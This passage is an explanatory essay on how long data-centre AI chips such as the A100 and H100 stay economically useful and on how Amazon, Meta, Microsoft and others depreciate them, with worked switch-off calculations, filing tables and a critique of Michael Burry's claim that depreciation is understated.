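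Google has publicly given a very different account of its own chips. Goedecke and Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, both report that the company has seven- and eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization". This shows that such chips can last that long, but not how many of the original batch are left. Google also designs and cools its TPUs itself, so the result may not apply to an H100 in another company's data center. Goedecke also reports that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed it had never retired an A100 server. The oldest of those servers were about five years old. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time, but their claims are specific and concern their own fleets, so they are better evidence than an anonymous estimate.

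Kshirsagar attributes chips' short lives to both wear and obsolescence. Even a chip in perfect condition can become so obsolete that running it wastes electricity.

### The switch-off rule with spare power

Start with an owner who has more power and space than chips to fill them. The purchase price of an old chip no longer matters, because the money is gone whether the chip runs or not. The chip should run as long as

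u × r > w × e + m

Here r is the rent per hour and u is the share of hours when someone pays it. On the other side, w is the power the chip needs in kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, and e is the price of a kilowatt-hour. The last term, m, is every other hourly cost that would stop if the owner switched the chip off, such as repairs and staff time.

An A100 draws up to 400 watts, according to Lockwood, and an H100 up to 700, according to the Tübingen ML Cloud (2026). Doubling these figures to cover the rest of the data centre gives 0.8 and 1.4 kilowatts. The other inputs are assumptions: electricity costs $0.08 a kilowatt-hour, other costs are $0.25 an hour, and a tenant rents the chip 80% of the time.

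The A100 then costs about $0.31 an hour to run, including $0.06 for electricity, and is worth running at any rent above $0.39. The H100 costs $0.36 and is worth running above $0.45. If electricity cost three times as much, the A100's threshold would rise only to $0.55.

Rents were well above these levels even near the bottom of the market. Kshirsagar says the A100's rent of $1.35 an hour in December 2025 was little more than its running costs. For that to be true, the other costs would have to be about $1 an hour, or nearly $9,000 a year for each chip. An owner's costs might be that high if they include the lease on the building, but an owner who has to pay the lease anyway saves nothing on it by switching the chip off.

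If the A100's rent falls by 20% a year from $1.35, it reaches $0.39 in the middle of 2031, eleven years after the chip's launch. At 30% a year, it gets there in the middle of 2029. An H100 starting from its October 2026 rent of $2.74 would last until late 2034 at 20% a year and late 2031 at 30%. Rents have not fallen this smoothly, so these dates are rough, but they all imply a lifespan well over three years.

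### The rule when power is scarce

Many owners can't get more power, so an old chip occupies watts that a new one could use. The old chip now has to do more than cover its running costs. For each kilowatt, it must also earn more than a new chip would have left after paying for itself. What the new chip has left is

v = (u × rent of new chip − its running cost − k) ÷ its power

where k is the hourly cost of owning the new chip:

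k = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) ÷ 8,760

The owner should keep the old chip as long as

(u × r − its running cost) ÷ w > v

If v is zero or negative, a new chip would not pay for itself, and the rule for spare power applies again.

Cao and colleagues derive a price of $75,000 per B200 from the list price of a complete eight-chip system. At that price, with an interest rate of 10% and a loss of value of 20% a year, k is $2.57 an hour. The chip draws roughly 1,000 watts, or about 2 kilowatts with everything else included. The median posted price in August 2026, $6.22 an hour, leaves about $1.00 per kilowatt-hour for a new B200.

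| Lowest rent at which the old chip should stay on | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare power | $0.39 | $0.45 |
| Scarce power, owner would have to buy a B200 | $1.39 | $2.20 |
| Scarce power, owner already has a B200 and can't sell it | $2.68 | $4.45 |

The posted rental price of an H100 that August was $3.38, so it was worth keeping even where power was scarce. The A100's December 2025 rent of $1.35 would have been slightly too low to justify keeping it there, though A100 rents rose during 2026. In the spring, when the B200 rented for $3.68, a new one would not quite have covered its cost on these inputs, so there would have been no reason to switch off a working H100 or A100 to make room for it.

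The last row of the table describes an owner who has new B200s but nowhere to plug them in. Because the B200s are already paid for, their price doesn't count in the comparison, which favors replacing the H100s. In a shortage, the owner could probably sell the B200s instead, so their price would count again. But a company that has promised B200s to a customer may not be able to sell them, and may have to retire H100s that are still quite profitable.

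Kshirsagar's argument about power leaves out the price of the new chip. In Princeton CITP's December 2025 note, he described a provider choosing between an old chip and new ones that earn "multiples" of its revenue on the same power, and he cited an index that rated Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times as efficient. Rents have not followed efficiency that closely. At the August prices, a B200 earned $3.11 per kilowatt of data-centre power, 29% more than the $2.41 an H100 earned. In December 2025, the A100 earned more per kilowatt than the H100, $1.69 against $1.50, because it uses much less power.

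These results are sensitive to Nvidia's prices. When new chips are scarce, Nvidia can raise the price until it gets most of the benefit of their better efficiency, which keeps v low and old chips in service. If the B200 cost about $35,000 and still rented for $6.22, v would rise to roughly $1.67, and an H100 at $3.38 would be on the margin. A glut of new chips would lower both their price and their rent, and both changes would hurt old chips.

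Swapping chips also takes time and building work, which the formula ignores. A rack of the newest systems needs far more power than an older rack and usually needs liquid cooling, so a hall full of A100s may need a refit first.

### What owners have done so far

Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in August and September 2023, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*. Nvidia had launched the K80 almost nine years earlier and the other two about seven. Azure retired its machines with V100s in September 2025, eight years after that chip's launch. The individual chips were somewhat younger than this, since Azure installed them after the launch and kept adding more.

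The dates show that a data-centre GPU can stay in service for more than three years. They do not show which version of the rule Microsoft was applying, because nobody outside the company knows what the machines were earning by then or what replaced them. The dates do not mark the end of the chips' economic lives either, since Cao and colleagues ran their V100s for a year after other owners had retired them. They also write that data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years, in line with warranties. Some owners do sell early, but a chip that one owner no longer wants can still be worth running somewhere with cheaper electricity.

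The end of software support gives owners another reason to retire a chip. Programs use Nvidia chips through a software layer called CUDA. Version 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100 and all older chips. V100s still work with earlier versions, but new models and tools are increasingly written for the newer one, so owners have to maintain old software or write replacements, as Cao and colleagues did. In the switch-off rule, losing support raises m and lowers r. It can't explain every retirement, since Azure retired its P100s two years before Nvidia dropped support for them.

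Some A100 contracts reportedly run until 2029, when the design will be nine years old. That would match the earlier of the two dates calculated above for spare power. Such a contract is stronger evidence than a forecast because a customer has agreed to pay, but without knowing the price, we cannot tell whether the chips' owner expects a good return in the last years or just enough to cover costs.

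### Moving old chips to lighter work

Chips have long economic lives only if they can move to lighter work, as Nvidia describes. MBI Deep Dives gives a timeline for a hypothetical A100. Its owner buys it in 2021 to train models, switches it in 2024 to answering users who pay extra for quick replies, and in 2026 to cheap bulk work where speed matters less. In this account, the chip is useful for six or seven years instead of two.

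Ma reports a similar argument from the research firm Alpine Macro, which expects demand for inference (running finished models) to grow much faster than demand for training. For inference, a larger number of old chips can often replace a few new ones. Alpine Macro adds that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

How much more an older chip costs to power depends on the size of the model. Cao and colleagues measured the electricity needed to produce a million tokens on each generation of chip. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the electricity cost a little under twice as much on an A100 as on an H100, and about 30 times as much on a V100. One reason is that the model does not fit in a V100's 16 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to spread it over at least 16 cards. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the electricity cost only two to three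 times as much on a V100 as on an H100.

With the purchase price spread over three years and included, the V100s were the cheapest way to run the small model at every electricity price the team tried. For the large model at US electricity prices, they cost $0.26 per million tokens, compared with $0.09 for second-hand H100s and $0.07 for second-hand A100s. Older chips can therefore still be useful for lighter work, but a chip with too little memory can do only some of it. The A100 with 80 gigabytes is in a much better position than the V100 was at the same age.

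The whole Blue Waters machine made a move of this kind. Until the end of 2019 it was a leading research machine for the US National Science Foundation. After that it was used successfully to make elevation maps from satellite images. But there was little new work for its GPUs, the most expensive part of the machine, because many of the new jobs ran on the ordinary processors and left the GPUs idle.

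Part of Kshirsagar's objection that there are too few buyers for old chips is that anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise. The companies that have these are largely the same ones that are trying to get rid of old chips, so he sees no spare capacity to absorb them.

This is a strong argument against high resale prices but a weaker one against long economic lives, because an owner can reassign a chip to lighter work without selling it. Amazon or Google can switch an A100 from training to serving customers in an afternoon, without moving it to another rack. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so most of this reassignment can happen in their own data centers. A neocloud with a single large tenant has fewer options when the tenant leaves.

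Power is the more serious problem. An old chip needs electricity even for lighter work, and in a data centre with no spare power, a new chip could use that electricity instead. SiliconANGLE makes a related point about ordinary servers, which the large clouds could keep for six years because there was always some web hosting or data analysis for them to do. GPUs cost more, improve faster and strain the power supply, so it is an open question whether they will stay useful for as long.

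Past retirements can't settle how long today's chips will run, because they involved so few chips. When the K80s and P100s grew old, Nvidia's data-centre business was a fraction of the $115 billion a year that Kshirsagar cites for 2025, and each old generation was tiny compared with the demand for computing that followed. The chips sold in 2025 and 2026 will reach the same age in the early 2030s. If demand has kept growing quickly, they will be a small part of total computing capacity and there should be work for them. If growth has slowed, owners will need to find lighter work for an enormous number of ageing chips at once, and those with cheap, spare power will be able to run theirs longest.

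## Reading a company's depreciation schedule

The useful life a company assigns to its servers is a forecast of how long it will use them. This forecast is a useful but imperfect guide to how long compute lasts. The people who make it can see the repair logs and the income, and auditors check the evidence for it, but managers have considerable discretion over the figure, and a longer life immediately raises reported profit.

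### What the rules require

US accounting rules require a company to spread the cost of its equipment, minus anything it expects to recover on disposal, over the years it expects to benefit from it. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) quotes an accounting guide that describes this as "a process of allocation, not of valuation". The useful life depends on the company's own plans, so a company that intends to sell its chips after three years should use a three-year life, even if the chips will run for another five years elsewhere.

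Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that resale value narrows the gap between such companies. Suppose two companies each buy $100 billion of servers (these figures are invented). One plans to sell them after three years for $40 billion, so it charges $20 billion a year. The other plans to run them for six years until they are worthless, so it charges $16.7 billion a year.

The company also chooses how to spread the charges over time. Hyperscalers generally use the straight-line method, but National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes that US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one with larger charges in the early years.

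When the facts change, the company revises its estimate of an asset's useful life and spreads the remaining book value over the years left. It leaves earlier years' accounts as they were, but it has to disclose how a material change affected profit. Usvyatsky stresses that a revision is not an admission of error. To call the old estimate an error, someone would have to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

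A separate test covers equipment that loses value faster than the schedule allows for. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that under US rules, a company adds up the cash it expects from using and eventually disposing of the equipment, without discounting later years. If the total is below book value, the company writes the equipment down to fair value, which is what a buyer would pay. Under international rules, the company discounts the future cash and compares book value with either the result or the net sale price, whichever is higher.

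For example, a company might own servers with a book value of $50 billion that it expects to bring in $55 billion, spread evenly over three years, and that would sell for $35 billion today. Under US rules it would not write them down, because the expected cash exceeds the book value. International rules discount that cash. At 10% a year it is worth $45.6 billion today, so the company would record a loss of $4.4 billion. If the expected cash then fell to $48 billion, US rules would require the company to write the servers down to their $35 billion sale value, a loss of $15 billion. US rules therefore tend to produce later but larger losses.

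Companies usually apply the impairment test to groups of assets rather than single chips, because chips earn money jointly with software, data and the rest of the business. A group can pass the test because some of its equipment is profitable, even if other equipment in it has lost most of its value. The lack of a write-down is therefore weak evidence that old chips are worth what the balance sheet shows.

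Unlike US rules, international rules also require a company to depreciate each significant component of an asset over its own life, as with an aircraft's frame and its engines. Cooper thinks this difference matters more than the honesty of anyone's estimates. If $60 billion of chips last four years and $40 billion of power and cooling equipment lasts ten, depreciation on separate schedules is $19 billion a year for the first four years. On a single schedule over the cost-weighted average life of 6.4 years, it is $15.6 billion a year.

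### Where to find each item

Large US companies publish an annual report on Form 10-K and shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Most of the useful information is in the notes to the financial statements.

| Item | Where it usually is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life and method | Notes on accounting policies or on property and equipment | Meta, end of 2024: straight-line, four to five years for servers |
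| Change of life and its effect on profit | Note 1, under "Use of Estimates" at Amazon | Amazon, 2025: six years to five for some servers |
| Rule for write-downs | Note on accounting policies | Meta: a review at least once a year |
| Original cost, depreciation to date, assets under construction | Note on property and equipment | Amazon, end of 2025: $172.5 billion of servers and networking equipment |
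| The period's total charge | Cash flow statement | Amazon, first quarter of 2026: $18.9 billion |

The depreciation line in Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) is easy to misread. It also covers video content and leased assets, so it is much larger than the charge for servers. The charge for Amazon's cloud business is closer to the server figure, though it includes buildings. That charge rose from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

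The income statement includes depreciation in broader categories instead of listing it separately. In its 2024 annual report, Meta puts depreciation on servers, networks and buildings under cost of revenue, and some infrastructure costs under research and development. Companies often disclose a change in useful life before the annual report, in a footnote to the quarterly results or on the call with analysts.

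### A $100 billion purchase over three to six years

A company buys $100 billion of servers, which bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. It depreciates them by the straight-line method and expects no resale value.

| Useful life | Charge per year | Yearly profit before tax while the charge lasts | Book value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | −$3.3 billion | $0 |
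| 4 years | $25.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $40 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $13.3 billion | $50 billion |

If the servers last six years, they bring in $180 billion and total profit is $80 billion under any of the four schedules. If they become worthless after four years, total profit is $20 billion. By then, a company on the six-year schedule will have reported $53.3 billion in profit and must take a single loss of $33.3 billion.

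Changing the useful life partway through affects the annual charge more than using the new life from the start. Suppose the company starts with a four-year life and extends it to six years after two. It has $50 billion left to charge over four more years, or $12.5 billion a year, compared with $16.7 billion a year if it had used six years from the start. Shortening the life raises the charge in the same way. If the company starts with six years and shortens to five after two, it has $66.7 billion left to charge over three years, so its annual charge rises from $16.7 billion to $22.2 billion.

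If spending is steady, a longer depreciation schedule raises reported profit only for the first few years. A company that buys $100 billion of servers every year and depreciates them over six years reports a charge of $16.7 billion in the first year, $33.3 billion in the second, and $100 billion from the sixth year on. A company that spends the same amount but uses a three-year schedule reaches $100 billion in the third year and stays there. From the sixth year the two companies report the same charge, but by then the first has reported $150 billion more profit in total. If spending keeps growing, the company with the longer schedule keeps reporting a lower charge. Amazon's spending on property and equipment of all kinds rose from $93 billion in the year to March 2025 to $151 billion in the year after.

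Straight-line depreciation can overstate profit in the early years even when the useful life is correct, so an investor who checks only whether six years is too long will miss the problem. If the servers' income falls by 20% a year, which is in the middle of the range for rents so far, and the company charges their cost in proportion to that income over six years, the first year's charge is $27.1 billion, compared with $16.7 billion under the straight-line method. After three years, the company would have charged $66 billion instead of $50 billion.

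### Changes in server lives

Companies repeatedly extended useful lives from 2020 to 2024, according to the National Law Review. Cooper says those lives were commonly three or four years before the extensions. These are the main changes since 2022, with their first-year effects unless marked otherwise.

| Company | Effective | Life in years | Reported reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers 4 → 5, networking 5 → 6 | Better hardware, software and data-centre designs | Depreciation −$3.6 billion, net loss $2.8 billion smaller |
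| Meta | Second and fourth quarters of 2022 | 4 → 4.5 → 5 | Slower performance gains in ordinary processors | Depreciation −$0.86 billion, net income +$0.69 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 → 6 | More efficient operation through software | Operating income +$3.7 billion (forecast) |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers 4 → 6, some networking 5 → 6 | A review of useful lives | Depreciation −$3.9 billion, net income +$3.0 billion |
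| CoreWeave | January 2023 | 5 → 6 | — | Total expenses −$0.02 billion |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers 5 → 6 | — | Depreciation −$3.2 billion, net income +$2.5 billion |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking → 5.5 | A review of useful lives | Depreciation −$2.9 billion, net income +$2.6 billion |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking 6 → 5 | Faster technology development, especially in AI | Depreciation +$1.4 billion, net income −$1.0 billion |

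The Amazon rows come from the filings that Hudson Labs collected. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Will Run its Servers For Up to 5 Years* gives the effect of Meta's 2022 changes. The Stack gives Microsoft's reason, and Parker's *The Useful Life Question* gives the figures for Microsoft and Alphabet. Cooper includes Oracle among the companies that have extended useful lives, and Parker cites press reports that Oracle now uses six years.

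CoreWeave's change looks trivial because the company was tiny in 2023, but it now applies the same six-year life to a very large fleet of mostly GPUs.

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) reviewed the latest annual reports of the five companies in the table and found no further changes. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers, and Microsoft gives a range of two to six. In December 2025, Usvyatsky expected companies that used six years for GPUs to follow Amazon in shortening that period. Rising rents for old chips during 2026 have probably made it easier for them to delay doing so.

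### Amazon and Meta in early 2025

Amazon finished a study of its equipment in the last quarter of 2024 and cut the useful life of some of it to five years. It also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost $920 million that quarter. According to Deep Quarry, Amazon expected the retirements to cost another $600 million in 2025. In the same weeks, Meta announced that it had completed its own assessment and was raising the useful life of certain servers and network assets to five and a half years.

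Parker, who runs an investment firm, considers this the most important evidence in the debate. He argues that two companies with much the same hardware drew opposite conclusions from the same public facts, so the resulting difference in profit came from how much leeway the depreciation estimate allows rather than from economics.

However, the two companies ended up closer together than the direction of the changes suggests. Meta now uses five to five and a half years, while Amazon uses five years for some of its servers and six for the rest.

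Amazon and Meta also use their machines differently. Amazon rents computing time to customers, who can move to a newer chip when one becomes available. Rajgopal notes that Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. It can keep an older machine on work such as ranking advertisements as long as the results are worth the cost of the electricity.

A depreciation schedule also depends on the company's mix of machines. Ordinary processors (CPUs) have been improving slowly, so an old one is not much worse than a new one. On a call about its 2022 results, Meta gave this as its reason for extending the useful lives of its CPU servers, and Data Center Frontier reported that the extensions left out AI servers. A company that mostly runs CPUs can reasonably lengthen the average life of its servers, while a company with a growing fleet of GPUs shortens the life it assigns to the GPUs.

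Amazon's quarterly figures fit this explanation. The shorter life added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025, $280 million in the second, $392 million in the third and about $500 million in the fourth, so the amount of affected equipment was growing quickly. Shortening a server's life from six years to five raises its annual depreciation by a thirtieth of its original cost if the server is new, and by an eighteenth if it is two years old. An extra $500 million a quarter therefore implies equipment that cost roughly $36 billion to $60 billion, between a fifth and a third of Amazon's servers and networking equipment. Amazon does not say which equipment is affected, but its stated reason for the change suggests AI hardware.

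The explanation fits Meta less well. Its servers and network assets at the end of 2024 had cost $68.4 billion. Extending their useful life from five years to five and a half would have cut the next year's depreciation by roughly $2 billion if their ages were evenly spread, and by less if the fleet was young, as Meta's probably was. The actual cut was $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Some of the equipment may previously have been depreciated over four years, the low end of Meta's earlier range, which could explain the larger cut. The most likely candidates are AI servers left out of the 2022 extensions.

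Even if the change did cover GPUs, five and a half years is not an unreasonable time to keep one, given how long Azure ran its V100s. Usvyatsky makes a stronger criticism, arguing that companies set useful lives for fleets of mostly CPUs and did not revisit them as GPUs became dominant. A useful life that suited Meta's pool of servers in January 2025 may not have suited it by December, when the pool had grown by 43%.

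Cooper adds that managers have a reason to be realistic, because assuming too long a life leads to higher charges later, or a loss if the company retires the equipment early. This restrains them somewhat, but the managers who enjoyed the higher profits may have left by then, and Cooper acknowledges that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they prefer investors to use.

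The amounts were modest compared with total profit. The shorter lives cost Amazon a little over 1% of its 2025 net income, and Meta's gain equalled about 4% of its 2024 net income. The two figures are not directly comparable because the one in Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* includes equipment bought during 2025, while Meta's covers only equipment already in service when the year began. The longer life also reduced depreciation on the equipment Meta bought in 2025, so its full benefit was larger than $2.92 billion.

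### What outsiders can't see

No company in Sean's review reports GPUs separately. The $172.5 billion in Amazon's property note, reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), covers AI chips, ordinary servers and network switches. Meta's equivalent was $98.0 billion at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Alphabet discloses only that servers and network equipment make up about 60% of its technical infrastructure. Readers cannot tell from a range such as Microsoft's "two to six years" which equipment gets two years and which gets six.

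The schedule also doesn't show how old the servers are. Suppose two companies each have $100 billion of servers on a six-year schedule, but one bought them a year ago and the other four years ago. Both report the same original cost and the same annual charge of $16.7 billion, although the first expects five more years of use and the second only two. Their depreciation to date would show the difference, since it would be $16.7 billion for the first and $66.7 billion for the second. But Amazon reports only a single total for depreciation to date, $177.1 billion, which covers its warehouses and offices as well as its servers. Its figures for original cost also include fully depreciated equipment that it still owns.

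Depreciation starts only when equipment enters service, so chips waiting for a finished building add nothing to the depreciation charge, even though they may already be losing value to newer models. At the end of 2025, Amazon had $71.7 billion of assets under construction and Meta had $50.5 billion. Alphabet had $78.6 billion not yet in service, according to the company's property note on edgar.tools (2026). Much of this roughly $200 billion is buildings. If half of it were servers with a six-year life, the three companies' combined charge would rise by nearly $17 billion a year once the servers entered service.

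Parker wants companies to disclose a useful life for each important type of equipment, the date of the last study and the evidence behind it, including resale prices. Without these details, outsiders have to estimate what the companies already know. Rajgopal had to use public data to estimate Meta's chip fleet. The investor Michael Burry claims that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, but that figure depends on his own view of how long the chips are worth keeping.

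## Testing whether a schedule understates the cost

In a series of posts that began in November 2025, Burry, who is known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretched depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as Fortune (2025) reported. He expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle to understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion over 2026 to 2028, which would overstate 2028 profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, according to Parker.

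The word "fraud" is the weakest part of the criticism. National Law Review rejects it because a longer useful life is only a change of estimate. But a legal estimate can still be too optimistic, so the numbers are worth checking.

### What the $176 billion assumes

Parker warns against relying on Burry's figures without a model that ties each company's hardware purchases to its depreciation schedule. The main public input is the hardware's economic life, which Burry thinks is closer to a replacement cycle of two to three years than to the four to six years that companies use.

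That is enough to work backwards. Suppose the five companies together buy S of hardware in each of the three years and charge it over six years, when it really lasts three. For every year's purchases in service, the annual charge is too low by S/3 − S/6, or S/6. One year's purchases are in service in 2026, two in 2027 and three in 2028, so the total gap is

S/6 + 2S/6 + 3S/6 = S

A gap of $176 billion therefore implies purchases of $176 billion a year. Other lives imply other amounts.

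| True life | Life in the accounts | Yearly purchases that give a $176 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 years | $176 billion |
| 3 years | 5 years | $220 billion |
| 2 years | 6 years | $117 billion |
| 2 years | 5 years | $135 billion |

Actual spending is higher than any of these. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of $650 billion for AI capital spending in 2026. If half of that goes to computing hardware, the share Kshirsagar assumes, purchases are $325 billion a year. Hardware bought before 2026 would reduce the gap somewhat, because a three-year schedule would already have charged most of its cost. Even so, $176 billion would probably be too low if chips lasted only three years.

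So the dispute is about the chips' useful life. Burry's premise is shaky because a replacement cycle measures how often buyers want newer chips. Big buyers move quickly to each new generation, but most keep the old chips running alongside the new ones. Barclays made a smaller correction than Burry, cutting its 2025 earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10%, according to Kshirsagar.

### Replies from Nvidia and Microsoft

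According to National Law Review's summary of a CNBC report, Nvidia replied within weeks that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen chips last and how heavily they use them. This is partly circular, since the customers' schedules are what is in dispute. How long chips have lasted in use is better evidence, and the retirement dates at Microsoft's Azure cloud support Nvidia's claim. Nvidia also has a stake in the answer beyond selling chips. In October 2025, Kshirsagar counted about $110 billion in Nvidia investments and financing commitments, some of them in companies that buy its chips.

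According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. He had sounded warier in an earlier interview, Dwarkesh's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, where he said he did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation. The two remarks are compatible, because a company can expect each chip to be useful for six years and still spread its purchases over several generations in case one ages badly.

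Jonathan Ross, the founder of the AI chip company Groq, goes further than Burry and thinks the right depreciation period is one year, according to MBI Deep Dives. The newsletter argues that this may suit a specialised company like Groq, but not a large cloud company that has other work for old chips.

### Long schedules as a subsidy

Kshirsagar is mainly concerned with how the accounting affects competition. He uses the example of Microsoft, which he estimates spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. Depreciating that $40 billion over three years creates an expense of about $13 billion a year, compared with about $6.5 billion over six years. He argues that the lower annual expense lets Microsoft supply OpenAI with cheap computing, which lets OpenAI charge business customers low prices. Those customers then build their systems around OpenAI's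 models, and by the time the full cost reaches Microsoft's accounts, switching has become too expensive for them.

His example understates the effect on reported profit because he counts only one year's purchases. If Microsoft buys $40 billion of hardware every year, the gap in annual depreciation between the two schedules peaks at $20 billion in the third year and closes by the sixth. That fits his claim that the advantage lasts three to six years.

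But a depreciation schedule doesn't produce cash. Microsoft pays the $40 billion when it buys the hardware, however it reports the expense afterwards, and it can't spend the extra reported profit on OpenAI. The subsidy can only work indirectly. Investors might supply capital on better terms because reported profits look good, as Kshirsagar mentions, or managers might set prices based on understated costs.

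New entrants can also choose long schedules, as CoreWeave has, though its rivals Nebius and Lambda use four to five years, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Incumbents have cheap capital and an existing customer base, which entrants lack, but they would have these under any schedule.

Kshirsagar acknowledged his uncertainty and described three possible futures. If models stop improving and switching is expensive, lock-in does the most harm. If models stop improving but switching is cheap, the incumbents have only wasted money. If models keep improving with more computing, the incumbents stay ahead because their models are better, and accounting matters less. In October 2025 he thought the evidence pointed to a plateau, but models have improved rapidly since then. This makes the third future the most relevant and weakens his case that the schedules decide who wins.

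He also compared the AI boom with the telecoms bust of 2001. Bankrupt telecoms companies left optical fibre that new owners could use for decades, but he argued that three-year-old chips would do little to help a new entrant compete. That is probably right for anyone trying to build the best models, but less true of cheap bulk work, where even second-hand V100s can compete on small models.

### Three questions with different evidence

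Rajgopal, writing in November 2026, thinks the whole debate mixes up three questions:

- **Does the company spread the cost too slowly?** If so, it overstates its profits.
- **Does it spend enough to stand still?** The money needed to keep a business where it is may be more than the depreciation charge.
- **Does the investment earn more than it costs to fund?** A company can report a profit and still earn less than its investors could get elsewhere.

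Showing that an old chip still works does not answer any of these questions. A chip can turn out to be a bad investment or a very good one, whether the company depreciates it sensibly or far too slowly.

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, concludes that AI hardware lasts about three years, according to Tully's account of his work. He counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. That tests whether the investment is profitable, but he uses it to estimate how long the chip lasts. The right test of a chip's lifespan is the switch-off rule, which ignores the purchase price.

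Brightman's figures suggest that old H100s pass this test. In his figures, an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and loses a little over $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%. Dividing each amount by its percentage gives the value he measured the return against, about $26,300 in the second year and $12,900 in the fourth. Those values fit a chip that cost about $33,000 and loses $6,700 of book value a year on a five-year schedule. If he counted this way, the fourth-year loss includes a $6,700 charge for money already spent, and the chip still brought in about $2,300 more than it cost to run.

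### A $40,000 H100 on three schedules

Zeoli argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) that a chip earns most of its money early and that no hyperscaler's schedule reflects this. In his example, an owner buys an H100 for $40,000 in 2023. After running costs, the chip earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second, $14,700 in its third, and about $12,000 a year after that. It earns $101,000 over six years, and the owner recovers the purchase price before the middle of the second year.

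The front-loaded schedule in the table again charges the cost in proportion to income, so the first year bears $12,900 of the $40,000.

| Year | Net cash | Profit, six-year straight-line | Profit, six-year front-loaded | Profit, three-year straight-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $25,800 | $19,600 | $19,200 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $11,100 | $10,800 | $4,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $8,000 | $8,900 | $1,400 |
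| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | $12,000 | $5,300 | $7,200 | $12,000 |

Total profit is $61,000 in every column. The usual six-year schedule makes first-year profit about a third higher than the front-loaded one does, even though six years is the correct lifespan in this example. The three-year schedule gets first-year profit nearly right but then overstates the cost, so the chip looks almost unprofitable in its third year. From the fourth year on, it records no depreciation.

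Zeoli's figure of $12,000 for the later years is close to what an H100 would earn if it were rented every hour at $1.70, the October 2025 contract price and the lowest so far. Rents have risen a lot since, so the table below recalculates those years starting from the $2.74 an hour that neocloud customers were paying in October 2026. As in the switch-off calculation, the chip is rented 80% of the time and costs $0.36 an hour to run.

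| Rent from the fourth year | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeoli's figures | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Stays at $2.74 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| Falls 30% a year from $2.74 | $16,000 | $10,300 | $6,300 | $33,000 |
| Halves each year from $2.74 | $16,000 | $6,400 | $1,600 | $24,000 |

After three years on the six-year schedule, the chip's book value is $20,000. It earns that back in every row, even when its rental price halves twice. The running cost excludes the building, so an owner who leases space would keep less. Still, six years now looks like a safe estimate for H100s bought in 2023.

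### Four values for one chip

People who argue about whether that $20,000 is too high are often measuring different things. Rajgopal distinguishes four measures of value, which give the following results for the same H100 in 2026, at the end of its third year.

| Measure | What it is | This H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | Price paid, minus depreciation so far | $20,000 |
| Value in use | Present value of the cash it will still earn for its owner | $29,800 |
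| Exit value | What a buyer would pay now | about $18,500 |
| Replacement value | Cost of buying the same amount of useful work today | about $41,000 |

The value in use is Zeoli's three remaining payments of $12,000, discounted at 10% a year. The exit value is the second-hand price that Cao and colleagues used, which covers only the card. The replacement value is based on the price of a new B200, about $75,000, and on rents in August 2026, when an H100 rented for 54% as much as a B200. This comparison overstates the H100's value, because the B200 will still have most of its life ahead of it.

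Historical cost is easy to check against the money spent but doesn't reflect today's market. Value in use is the right basis for deciding whether to keep a chip, but it depends on managers' forecasts and outsiders can't see it. Exit value doesn't depend on those forecasts, but the market for used chips is thin, and many published figures, including those that IntuitionLabs collected for the third quarter of 2026, are asking prices or indicative ranges rather than completed sales. Replacement value is the most direct measure of obsolescence. It normally falls quickly as new chips do the same work for less money, but the figure here is high because new chips were scarce.

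Burry's supporters tend to cite resale value. National Law Review refers to a *Wall Street Journal* report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule also halves book value after three years, so the evidence is less damaging than it sounds. It does support a front-loaded schedule, which would put book value at about $14,300 by then.

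### How growth flatters margins

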